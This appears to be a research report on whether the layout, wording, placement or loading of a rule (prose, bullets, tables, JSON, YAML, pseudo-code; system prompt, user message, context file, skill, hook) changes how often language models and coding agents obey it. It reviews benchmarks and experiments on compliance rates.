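# Does the format of a rule change whether language models obey it?

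## How a rule reaches a language model and how obedience is measured

Instruction following is how closely a large language model's behavior matches the instructions in its input. Few developers can retrain a model, so they write down what they want ("answer in French", "run the tests before committing") and rely on the model to comply. In this report, a rule is one such instruction, specific enough to check against the model's output or actions.

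A programmer can write the same rule as a sentence in a paragraph, a bullet in a list or a line of configuration. They can put it in an application's standing instructions, a chat message or a file that a coding agent loads from the project. Programmers mostly choose between these options without controlled evidence, as Eliav noted in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026).

### Messages, roles and tokens

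A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers software library. Software turns a list of messages into that sequence by inserting control tokens, reserved markers that show where a message starts and whose it is. The markers can differ even between models built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's text in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B, which shares its base model, puts a role marker before each message. According to Hugging Face, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

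The markers divide the sequence by role. OpenAI (2025) lists five roles in its description of the format behind its gpt-oss models:

- system: the model's identity, the date, the reasoning effort and the built-in tools
- developer: the application's instructions and any further tools
- user: typically the request
- assistant: the model's own replies and tool calls
- tool: the results of those calls

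The developer message here contains what most people call the "system prompt", so the term can refer to different parts of the sequence in different products. The list also gives the order of priority when instructions conflict, an example of an instruction hierarchy. A role marker is only a few tokens, so any extra weight a system message carries has to come from training.

The sequence may be short in a chat window, but a coding agent's is much longer, and software writes a large part of it. This software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and loops until the task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends instructions, tool definitions and messages to the model, which returns either a final reply or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists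 files. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. Codex adds a description of its file and network permissions and a note of the working directory before the user's first message, so a rule that the user types always reaches the model along with other text.

The model retains nothing between these requests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows what follows from this with a minimal agent called Ark. At every request, Ark resends its system prompt, the task, the project's instruction file, a summary of progress and only the four most recent steps. A rule in the instruction file therefore reaches the model every time, while a rule the agent read in another document may be gone five steps later.

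Ark's instruction file, AGENTS.md, is a context file, which is a project file of instructions that a harness loads at the start of a session. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. A skill is a folder of instructions, but the model first receives only a short description of it and can then choose to open the rest. Claude Code's documentation recommends the context file for facts that matter in every session and skills for multi-step procedures.

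### Four meanings of "format"

People who ask whether format matters may have any of these in mind:

- layout: the visual or syntactic form of a rule, such as prose, bullets, a table, XML, JSON or YAML
- wording: the sentence itself, for instance a direct command, a conditional or a prohibition
- placement: the part of the input that carries the rule, such as the system prompt, a user message, a context file or a tool description
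- loading: whether the rule is always present or enters the input only when something fetches it

Take the rule "use the logger, not print", which a Python project might adopt so that its messages end up in a log file. In prose it is one sentence in a paragraph:

```
Keep functions short. Use the logger, not print. Put new tests
in the tests folder.
```

As a Markdown bullet:

```
- Use the logger, not print.
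```

And as YAML, a common syntax for configuration files:

```
logging:
  use: logger
  forbid: print
```

The YAML version changes the wording as well as the layout. The rule is no longer a sentence, and "forbid" has replaced "not". A stricter conversion would keep the whole sentence as a quoted value under a key such as "rules". Conversions in real projects are seldom that strict, so a before-and-after comparison usually can't separate the effect of layout from that of wording.

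Each version of a rule can go in several places. A developer can put it in the system prompt, where it applies to every conversation with the application. A user can type it into a message next to the request. A team can commit it to a context file, which loads at the start of the session. Claude Code delivers this file as a user message after the system prompt. A rule can go in the body of a skill, which loads only when the model opens the skill. Claude Code can also tie a rule to a file path, so that the rule loads when the model reads a matching file.

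### The format of the answer

A rule may demand a format, such as "reply only in valid JSON". Much of the research on "format" is about whether a model reasons worse when it has to follow such a rule. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, had models solve hard competition math problems either in free text or inside a JSON schema. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON, largely because its answers hit the length limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that when software forced valid syntax during generation, the share of validly formatted answers rose from 55.7% to 92.2% and accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%.

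Those experiments measure how much worse a model performs when it has to answer in JSON. They don't test whether writing a rule in JSON changes how well a model obeys it, which is the subject of this report. Here, a demand for JSON output is just another rule that a model may obey or break.

### Checks, judges and baselines

The most dependable measure of obedience is a program that inspects the output. For the logger rule, a script can parse each Python file for calls to print, and it will return the same result every time. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran 369,753 such checks on 15 models, with rules like a banned letter or an exact number of paragraphs. Many practical rules, such as "keep the explanation concise", are hard to check this way. For those, researchers usually give a second language model a record of the run and a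 written rubric, and have it judge whether the rule was followed.

Judges also make errors. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks. Code alone settled only 13.3% of the verdicts, and a judge took part in the rest. An earlier configuration of that judge agreed with human labels on 69.0% of 919 verdicts. When the team replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, the two agreed on 62.1% of the 116 verdicts where both gave a clear label. Cohen's kappa was 0.163, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A gap of a few points between two placements calls for caution if it depends on such a judge's verdicts.

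A verdict can also be "not applicable". An agent that writes a function with no messages in it has had no chance to break the logger rule, and Huang and colleagues leave such cases out of the count. The compliance rate is the share of the remaining checks that the model passes. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether each check covers a function or a whole session. If an agent uses the logger correctly in 95% of functions and its lapses are independent, it has about a 13% chance of completing a 40-function session without a violation.

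A high obedience rate may not be due to the rule. If every file in a repository already uses the logger, an agent may well copy the habit unprompted. Running the same task without the rule provides a baseline. Huang and colleagues withheld rules from nine model builds and gave a rule a label when at least five of the nine behaved alike. They did this for 287 of their 642 rules; for others they relied on existing annotations, some of unknown origin. Rules that ask for something the models would not do unprompted are called "against-prior" rules. All 12 models in the main test scored lower on these than on the whole set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This comparison understates the difference because against-prior rules supply just over half of the verdicts in the whole set. Compared with the remaining rules alone, the average gap is roughly 12 points.

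### Many rules at once

Specifications usually contain more than one rule, so a second useful measure is the perfect-response rate, the share of responses that obey every rule given. If a model obeys each of N rules independently with probability p, it obeys all of them with probability p^N.

| p | 10 rules | 20 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
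| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

A model that obeys 97 rules in 100 thus produces a flawless response to an 80-rule specification about one time in eleven. A change of layout or wording might cause a small difference in p, which would lead to a large difference in how often the whole response is flawless.

The formula assumes that failures on different rules are independent, which holds fairly well. Vasileva measured how often failures on two rules coincide, over 601 pairs of rules, and found a mean correlation of only +0.067. The formula makes sense for one model at a time but can mislead badly on pooled data. At eight rules, the 15 models together obeyed about 41% of individual rules, so the formula predicts that under 0.1% of responses (0.41^8) would obey all eight, but 5.7% did. Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very unequal models. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed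 79.8% of its checks and Kimi K2.6 passed 15.5%, and a few strong models can supply most of the flawless responses. Failures also cluster more in some models than in others.

The value of p also varies from rule to rule. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o was given each rule on its own and obeyed a ban on commas every time, but a rule on the number of sentences only 73% of the time. When the probabilities differ, their product replaces p^N, so if one rule has a probability of 0.73, the perfect-response rate can't exceed 73%, however easy the other rules are.

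A more serious problem is that p falls as rules are added. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports a follow rate of about 0.96 for a single instruction. With twenty instructions, the rate was 0.60 for a Claude Sonnet model, 0.43 for a Gemini model and 0.20 for GPT-5-mini. Raising 0.96 to the twentieth power gives a prediction that 44% of responses will follow all twenty instructions. With 0.60, the same formula gives about four in 100,000.

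The perfect-response rate can also fall to zero for every format. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules no response was perfect in any layout or placement. At that point, only the compliance rate can show whether bullets do better than prose.

### What a fair test holds fixed

To test whether layout affects obedience, an experimenter has to change the layout and keep the rule's wording, placement and loading the same, along with the task, the model and the neighbouring rules. Tests of wording, placement or loading likewise require changing only that factor. Eliav's experiment is a good example because it tested the same rules as Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, with each version placed separately in the system prompt and the user message, and ran 20 trials of every combination.

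Other experiments isolate a single factor. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) tested layout by comparing the same instructions as prose and as nested XML in a system that drafts tender documents, with 31 runs of each. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested three wordings of a demand for strict JSON output, and compliance ranged from 13.1% to 20.6% over six models. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) moved a rule within a document without changing its text. Compliance went from 23% to 42%, but the whole effect came from one of the two models tested, while the other's compliance stayed between 3% and 6% in every position.

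Raw totals can mislead when a benchmark was not built for the comparison. In the main test of Huang and colleagues, models obeyed 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions and 54.5% of those in user messages. Every rule in a user message was against-prior, but only some of those in tool descriptions were, so placement alone may not explain the gap.

When a rule moves from a context file into a skill and compliance drops, the model may have opened the skill and disobeyed the rule, or it may never have opened the skill. The output looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a log of what entered the model's input. The fix is a better description of the skill if the model never opened it, and a change to the rule itself if the model did.

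## Four views of what makes a model obey a rule

Suppose a coding agent keeps calling print even though its instructions include the logger rule. The programmer could put the rule under a clear heading, move it to the system prompt, reword it, or add a script that rejects any code that calls print. The choice depends on whether the programmer thinks a model obeys because of the rule's layout, the authority of the message that contains it, its wording and content, or enforcement by software outside the model.

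### Layout

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advise developers to mark up long prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide to its current Claude models, recommends wrapping instructions, background material and input in separate XML tags, which are paired labels in angle brackets. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends Markdown headings and lists to mark sections and their hierarchy, and XML tags to show where content such as a reference document begins and ends. Google's *Prompt design strategies* accepts either tags or Markdown headings, but not both in the same prompt.

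The main argument for markup is that a long prompt often contains text that looks like a rule but isn't one. A programmer might paste in an old style guide for the agent to summarize, and the guide might include the line "use print for progress messages". Tags around the guide mark that line as part of the text to summarize. Without them, the model has to infer this from the meaning. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding agent whose system prompt has nine tagged sections, extends the argument to the rules themselves. It argues that clear boundaries make a model less likely to apply an instruction from one section to another.

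Training may also explain why format matters. Models are trained on a great deal of marked-up text, and OpenAI attributes the success of certain prompt formats to the way it trains its models. In *Prompt Engineering with Anthropic Claude*, Zoneraich (2024) reports from a workshop by the Anthropic prompt engineer Zack Witten that Claude's training data contained XML tags. However, Anthropic stated in older documentation that it had not trained Claude on any canonical set of tags, and advised developers to choose names that fit the contents. The training argument therefore supports using tags, but not any particular tag names.

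None of the three general guides cites a test for its advice on markup. Among the developers' guides, only OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, written for a model from 2025, cites any. OpenAI suggests starting with Markdown and says it has improved this model's adherence to information in XML. In its tests with many documents in the input, XML did well and JSON did "particularly poorly", though OpenAI gives no figures. Those tests were about using documents, so they don't show that a model breaks more rules when the rules are in JSON. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on tags or delimiters and concentrates on wording.

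The guides recommend boundaries between sections, but none of them recommends turning a rule into configuration. Anthropic suggests JSON for data such as test results, and numbered lists or bullets for instructions whose order or completeness matters. It also says that the style of a prompt may carry over into the answer, so removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the output. This is one way layout could directly affect obedience, since a rule against Markdown may work better if the prompt around it is plain prose.

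### Authority of the message

According to the authority view, the same sentence has more influence in some messages than in others because model developers train models to rank sources of instructions. OpenAI says message roles carry "differing levels of authority", with developer messages ahead of user messages. It compares the developer message to a function definition and the user's messages to the function's arguments. By this analogy, a logger rule in the developer message applies to every later request, including a request to print something.

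This view explains how a model can choose between two equally emphatic instructions when layout and wording can't settle the matter. Anyone who can add text to the input can write "this is the most important rule" or wrap a sentence in tags, but a user normally can't add the control tokens that mark a developer message. A model trained to respect those tokens can use them to decide which instruction to follow. The name of the role doesn't matter much. When OpenAI renamed system messages "developer" messages for its reasoning models, the programmer Simon Willison called the change "purely aesthetic", since the old system prompts seemed to work exactly as before.

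Authority can also affect how an agent treats the code it is working on. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) finds that the ranking agents use to resolve conflicts between messages also decides conflicts between an instruction and the code. The study distinguishes rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", which an agent should follow, from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can check against the code and may find to be false. An agent that gives the whole file priority will treat both as binding. The study's remedy is one sentence, which the maker of a harness could add to the system prompt for every user.

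Order may instead explain some of these effects. OpenAI reports that when two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 usually obeys the later one. A user message usually comes after the system prompt, so recency favors the lower-ranked message. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI appends the instructions in a request's top-level field after the input, which would strengthen them if recency matters and make no difference if only rank does. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) also cites earlier research that found formal instruction hierarchies unreliable and models more responsive to social cues such as expertise.

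### Wording and content

The developers' guides are more specific about wording than about markup. Anthropic recommends stating what to do instead of what to avoid, for example by asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" rather than forbidding Markdown. It also recommends giving a reason, and in one example it replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic expects Claude to generalize from the explanation, so a model might also avoid other symbols that the engine can't read.

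Some rules fail because the model takes them too literally. Google warns that if a prompt asks Gemini 3 for a company's profit and adds "Do not infer", the model may fail to do basic arithmetic. Google advises asking for calculations based strictly on the supplied text instead. Similarly, OpenAI says that a model told "you must call a tool before responding to the user" may invent the tool's inputs if it doesn't have enough information. The remedy is to add an instruction to ask the user for what is missing. Moving either rule to another message or putting it in a table would not fix the problem.

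Extra emphasis can also make a model apply an instruction too often. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier Claude models, so a line like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may now make them overuse the tool. Anthropic advises changing it to "Use this tool when...".

The best argument that content matters comes from comparing rules that reach the agent in the same way. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines individual instructions in context files and finds that compliance is strongly bimodal. Instructions cluster at two levels, so an average for the whole file would describe few of its rules. All the instructions arrive through a context file, so placement can't explain the split.

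McMillan's experiment also supports this view over explanations based on the structure of a file. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position, the number of files and the presence of a contradicting instruction. None had a detectable effect on whether the agent put a required comment in each function. The task mattered more, and compliance differed by 26.2 percentage points between two tasks of similar length. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. The experiment didn't compare bullets with prose or YAML, so it doesn't test the layout view.

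Other instructions compete with the rule too. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, finds that the median project gives its agent 818 words of instructions, and a tenth of projects give more than 3,010. A programmer who moves one sentence into such a file changes both where it appears and how many other instructions surround it.

### Enforcement outside the model

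People who favor enforcement accept that text influences a model but deny that it can guarantee anything. In *Authoring Agent Skills*, Destefanis (2026) asks who decides that each mechanism runs and what it guarantees. The harness always loads a context file, but the model may ignore its contents. The model usually decides whether to open a skill. A hook, by contrast, is a command or other handler that the harness runs at a fixed event, whatever the model decides. In Claude Code, a hook can inspect a tool call before it runs and block it. To enforce the logger rule, a hook could block any edit that adds a print call.

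Destefanis therefore recommends putting steps that need judgment in a skill and steps that must happen every time in a hook. Simple arithmetic supports this policy, since even at 99% compliance per function, about a third of 40-function sessions would contain a violation. Better wording might raise the 99%, but only a check can stop the remaining violations from reaching the finished code.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested this view with four coding agents and a 278-word rules file. A filter blocked every forbidden request that agents sent through it, and Dhuri concluded that the file "acted as advice". That conclusion is partly an interpretation, because Dhuri couldn't test whether the file changed the agents' behavior at three of the four boundaries. An error in the run script had put sessions both with and without the file behind the filter there.

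A check enforces only what its program tests for, which may not match the rule's purpose. A ban on print calls would also reject a command-line tool that legitimately prints its results, and an agent could satisfy the ban by writing no messages at all. Even with a hook, the agent needs the written rule to know what to do instead.

A model can also receive instructions after a check finds a violation. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) compares three ways to help an agent follow a project's policy: reminding it that the policy exists, quoting the relevant rule, and, after a violation, naming the broken clause and asking for a fix. In the third, the check happens outside the model, but the model still has to act on the result.

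### One move, four predictions

If a programmer moves the logger rule from a bullet in the system prompt to YAML in CLAUDE.md, the rule's placement changes along with its layout, because the model receives CLAUDE.md in a user message. If the YAML reads "forbid: print", the wording changes too.

| View | What should happen | What to do if compliance falls |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Compliance changes, because YAML and bullets mark a rule differently | Restore the bullet but leave it in the file |
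| Authority | Compliance falls, mainly when a user asks for print | Return the rule to the system prompt in either layout |
| Wording and content | Compliance falls if the YAML is less clear than the sentence or the file adds competing rules | Keep the full sentence and shorten the file |
| Enforcement | Neither version guarantees compliance | Add a check for print calls |

The layout view doesn't predict whether bullets or YAML will work better here, since none of the guides compares them for rules. The programmer could tell the explanations apart by trying both layouts in both places, with the sentence and surrounding text unchanged. A difference in obedience between the bullet and the YAML in the same place would support the layout view. A difference between the two places that grows when a user asks for print would support the authority view. If all four versions do equally well and only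 "forbid: print" does worse, the wording is responsible.

### Where the views part

These views are largely compatible. Tags can stop a model from mistaking pasted text for an instruction, while roles settle conflicts between the developer's and the user's instructions. Clear wording helps in both cases, and a hook catches some of the remaining failures. Anthropic gives advice on tags, wording and the system prompt in a single guide. The disagreements are about how large each effect is and whether it holds generally.

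One question is whether layout still matters once the content is fixed. Eliav found no reliable advantage for Markdown in any of five models, and one did better with plain text. Defenders of layout can point to earlier work, which Eliav also cites, where changes in spacing, separators and letter case moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. But that work measured task performance, and a model can get more answers wrong without breaking more rules.

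If authority determines whether a model obeys a rule, rules should work at least as well in the system prompt as in the user message. Eliav found that, with 160 rules, two models did better when the rules were in the system prompt, two did better when they were in the user message, and a fifth showed no difference. Someone who holds the authority view could reply that ranking sources matters most when their instructions conflict, whereas Eliav put all the rules in one block. Google's advice about order within a prompt is also inconsistent. For Gemini 3, Google recommends putting essential constraints in the system instruction or at the very beginning of the user prompt. In its cloud documentation for the same models, it recommends putting the most critical restrictions last, because the model may drop prohibitions and word limits that come too early.

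The views also differ on whether putting a rule in a file weakens it. The authority view implies that it does in Claude Code, where the file has the rank of a user message. Yet in the study of stale instruction files, agents followed a file even when the code contradicted it, which suggests that they don't take files lightly. This is still consistent with Destefanis's description of files as advisory, because text can strongly influence an agent without guaranteeing that it obeys. A direct test would compare the same sentence in the system prompt and in a file, with the same text around it in both.

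Finally, a result in one harness may not carry over to another. When Dhuri gave four agents the same rules file, Codex CLI's pass rate on tests it couldn't see fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Two rules in the file conflicted on these tasks. One called for idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request, and the other called for doing exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the keys and failed tests that didn't allow for them, so its score fell partly because it obeyed a rule that the other agents didn't follow.

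Each agent also ran a different model, and prompts may not transfer between models. OpenAI notes that even snapshots within one model family can produce different results, and Anthropic advises developers to re-check any technique measured on one model before using it with another. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that the OpenCode harness already adapts its rules to the model. Its prompt for Claude allows emojis if the user explicitly asks for them, while its prompt for GPT models bans them. To tell whether the harness or the model causes a difference, an experimenter would have to run the same model in several harnesses.

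## Prose, lists, tables and structured config with the same content

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent versions of a prompt, then searched for the versions on which a model did best and worst. They found a 76-point gap in accuracy on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, a model that is now several generations old. People who argue that layout matters cite this gap, which shows how badly an unlucky choice of format can turn out. Two versions picked at random would usually be much closer in accuracy.

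In 2024, He and colleagues compared plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Eliav, who reviews both studies, reports that no format was best overall and that more capable models were less sensitive to the format, though it still affected them. Both studies measured task accuracy rather than how often the models broke rules.

### The same rules in four layouts

Eliav's July 2026 experiment counted the rules that models broke. Each model had to write a short essay while obeying 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, an exact number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. Every other rule told the model to include or avoid a particular word. A program checked every rule.

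The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models, which ran with their reasoning mode off. Each model wrote 960 essays, 20 for each combination of rule count, layout and placement.

The plain-text layout was the Markdown layout with the markup removed. It still listed one rule per line, so comparing the two tests only the effect of the symbols. The prose layout ran the rules together in sentences, so comparing it with plain text tests whether giving each rule its own line helps. The fourth layout was a Markdown table.

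The table below gives the perfect-response rate in percent. Each figure combines all four layouts and both placements, for a total of 160 responses.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
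| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With 80 rules, Gemini Flash still wrote three perfect responses and Qwen 27B wrote one, so the claim in Eliav's abstract that every model is at zero by then is slightly too strong. From 120 rules on, no model wrote a perfect response in any layout.

### How rules interfere with each other

With 10 rules, 93.8% of Sonnet 5's responses were perfect. If it obeyed each rule independently and all rules were equally hard, that would imply a success rate of about 99.4% per rule. With 80 rules, about 60% of its responses (0.938^8), or 96 out of 160, would then be perfect, but none were.

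Solving the same formula for the failure rate per rule that would produce each result gives 0.6% at 10 rules, 1.4% at 20 and 3.5% at 40. At 80 rules the rate was probably 5% or more, since a rate of 5% would still produce two or three perfect responses. Each rule therefore became harder to obey as the list grew.

The mix of rules also changed with the length of the list. The five fixed rules, which Eliav considers harder than the word rules, made up half of the shortest list and 3% of the longest. So the assumption that all rules are equally hard is wrong, but that doesn't explain the gap. If all of Sonnet 5's failures at 10 rules came from the fixed rules, its rate at 80 rules should still be 93.8%. If they all came from the five word rules, the 75 word rules in the 80-rule list should lower the rate to 0.938^15, or about 38%. The actual rate is far below both.

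Eliav also scored the five fixed rules alone, and compliance with them fell to the same low level by the time the list reached 80 rules. This is better evidence of interference, because these five rules never changed. When the list was short, Sonnet 5 obeyed all five in at least 93.8% of its responses.

The essay task may exaggerate the problem. A short essay has little room for dozens of required words, and a model that includes them may exceed the word limit or add a paragraph. In a coding project, many rules apply to different files or steps, so they may conflict less. The experiment shows that the number of rules can matter far more than their layout, but 80 rules isn't a general limit for specifications.

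### Markdown, plain text and prose

The next table shows the compliance rate per rule for Markdown minus the rate for plain text, in percentage points. A negative number means the model obeyed more rules without the markup.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +5.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
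| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| Qwen 35B | +0.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| Qwen 27B | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Of the 30 differences, 28 are smaller than 2.5 points, and for most models the better format changes at least twice. Gemini Flash did 5.1 points better with Markdown at 80 rules but slightly worse with it at 120.

Only Qwen 35B did clearly better with one layout. Plain text beat markup at every count above 10, and at 160 rules the gap reached 4.8 points, or nearly eight more broken rules per essay with markup. Haiku did better with markup as the list grew, but by at most 2.1 points. Each layout was tested on just 40 essays per model at each rule count, and the differences have no confidence intervals, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user message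 had a larger effect than the markup in four of the five models.

At 40 and 80 rules, four of the five models obeyed rules in running prose about as well as rules in a plain list, with differences of at most 1.1 points. For the same four models, results with tables were within 2.5 points of those with plain text.

Gemini Flash was the exception. With the rules in prose, its compliance rate was 18.1 points lower than with plain text at 40 rules and 10.7 points lower at 80. With the rules in a table, it was 15.0 points lower at 80. Eliav read the affected responses and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. The layout seems to have disrupted the separation between the model's reasoning and its answer. This is a different problem from reading a rule and breaking it, and it may be specific to this version of Gemini.

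A compliance score can partly hide such a breakdown, because an answer with no essay in it still passes many of the rules that forbid a word. The Qwen models had a milder problem. In 43 of their responses, Eliav found a valid essay inside leaked planning text or followed by a copy of itself. When Eliav rescored those essays alone, no rate changed by more than a few tenths of a point.

### Rules in JSON

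Eliav left JSON and YAML for future work, so these results don't cover rules written as configuration. There is little evidence on such rules. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* compared prose with nested XML, but only in one system for drafting tender documents. Two other experiments from 2026 tested JSON and pseudo-code. None of the three compared a simple list of rules with the same list in YAML, which is the choice a programmer faces with the logger rule.

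*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested JSON in a security filter that checks what a programmer types before it reaches a coding agent. A language model receives a written policy as its system prompt and decides whether to allow the text, block it or send it for review. One rule, for example, is to block test passwords that follow a real format. The team ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, on 927 prompts with the original policy and again with the same content as JSON. Accuracy fell from 96.8% with the original to 90.7% with JSON, an increase from about 30 errors to about 86.

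Park and colleagues describe this as natural language outperforming JSON. Their natural-language file has section headings and bulleted rules, so the experiment compares JSON with a typical Markdown-style rules file rather than with continuous prose. They suggest that models may treat JSON as data instead of as instructions, which would be an effect of layout.

Layout may not explain the whole gap. The team wrote the policy as text and spent about 15 minutes improving it after looking at its errors, but didn't do the same for the JSON version. The paper doesn't print the JSON version, so readers can't check whether the conversion kept every sentence intact. One of the team's explanations for the gap is that a phrase such as "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical" conveys more than a JSON rule would. If the JSON version lost phrases like that, the wording changed as well as the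 layout.

With the original policy, the model missed 3.5% of the prompts it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. With JSON, it missed 7.3% but wrongly blocked only 1.3%. The two JSON rates account for only about 34 of the 86 errors. The rest may be harmless prompts that the model sent for review, but Park and colleagues put the share of review verdicts below 2%, which is too low to account for them all. The result is a reason to test a JSON policy before relying on it, but it's weak evidence about how much worse JSON is, especially for other models.

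### Rules in pseudo-code

Code can show how conditions fit together, which prose often leaves unclear. Take a made-up bank rule: "Approve the card if the customer has an account and a high income or large savings." A customer with large savings but no account might or might not qualify. Pseudo-code settles the question:

```
if has_account and (high_income or large_savings):
    approve
else:
    refuse
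```

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested rules in this form on 125 banking tasks from SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers under a written procedure. In 39 tasks the agent should carry out the request, and in the other 86 it should refuse because the customer doesn't meet the conditions. To pass, the agent has to take the right actions and leave the bank's database in the right state.

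The team rewrote the benchmark's official prose as pseudo-code and used a program to confirm that the text of each condition stayed identical. Separately, they reorganized the procedure to group everything by the customer's goal, put logins before the checks that need them and explain how to verify each condition. They wrote the reorganized procedure as both prose and code, which gives four versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

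| Model | Official content, prose | Official content, code | Reorganized content, prose | Reorganized content, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 52.8 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

With the official content, code helped the stronger model by 14.4 points and hurt the weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, by 12.8, both statistically significant differences. The text connecting the conditions in the code was in Chinese, which may explain part of the weaker model's loss. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test in English, it lost only 5.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

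With the reorganized content, the difference between prose and code almost disappeared for both models. Code apparently helped DeepSeek because it made the structure of a muddled text explicit, and well-organized prose could do the same. Extra information alone wasn't enough. When the team added the verification instructions to the end of the official prose, DeepSeek's pass rate rose only to 76.8%, an increase that could be chance.

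Four more models took the test with the official prose and with the reorganized code. GPT-4o-mini gained 14.4 points with the code, while the other three gained between 0 and 7.2 points, none significantly. Because content and layout changed together, these results don't isolate the effect of code. They do suggest that a rewrite helps most where the original text was causing failures.

The logger rule has no branches or required order, so writing it as pseudo-code would clarify little. A release procedure with exceptions and approvals would be a better candidate, provided the team tests the pseudo-code on the model that will follow it.

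### Layout of reference material and whole prompts

Much of the other evidence on structured formats concerns information that a model looks up. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models on writing database queries. The models searched files that described the database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation meant to save tokens. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON, and the differences were not significant.

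Scores varied more between formats for individual models than the averages suggest. The gap between the best and worst formats was 1.8 to 5.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9.8 to 20.1 points for the five open-weight models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also sensitive to format, scoring 84% with YAML and 72% with Markdown. Some of this is chance, because the best of four scores would be above the worst even if format had no effect, and McMillan ran each test only once.

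Layout can affect a model's recall of facts very differently from its obedience to rules. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the same five models long documents full of invented facts and asked about them. Up to about 64,000 tokens, recall was nearly perfect in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38.3% of questions correctly from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the other three layouts, although its obedience to rules had differed by at most 2.1 points between Markdown and plain text. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 instead did best with plain text, partly because it refused fewer questions in that layout. Good advice about marking up documents may therefore be of little help in writing rules.

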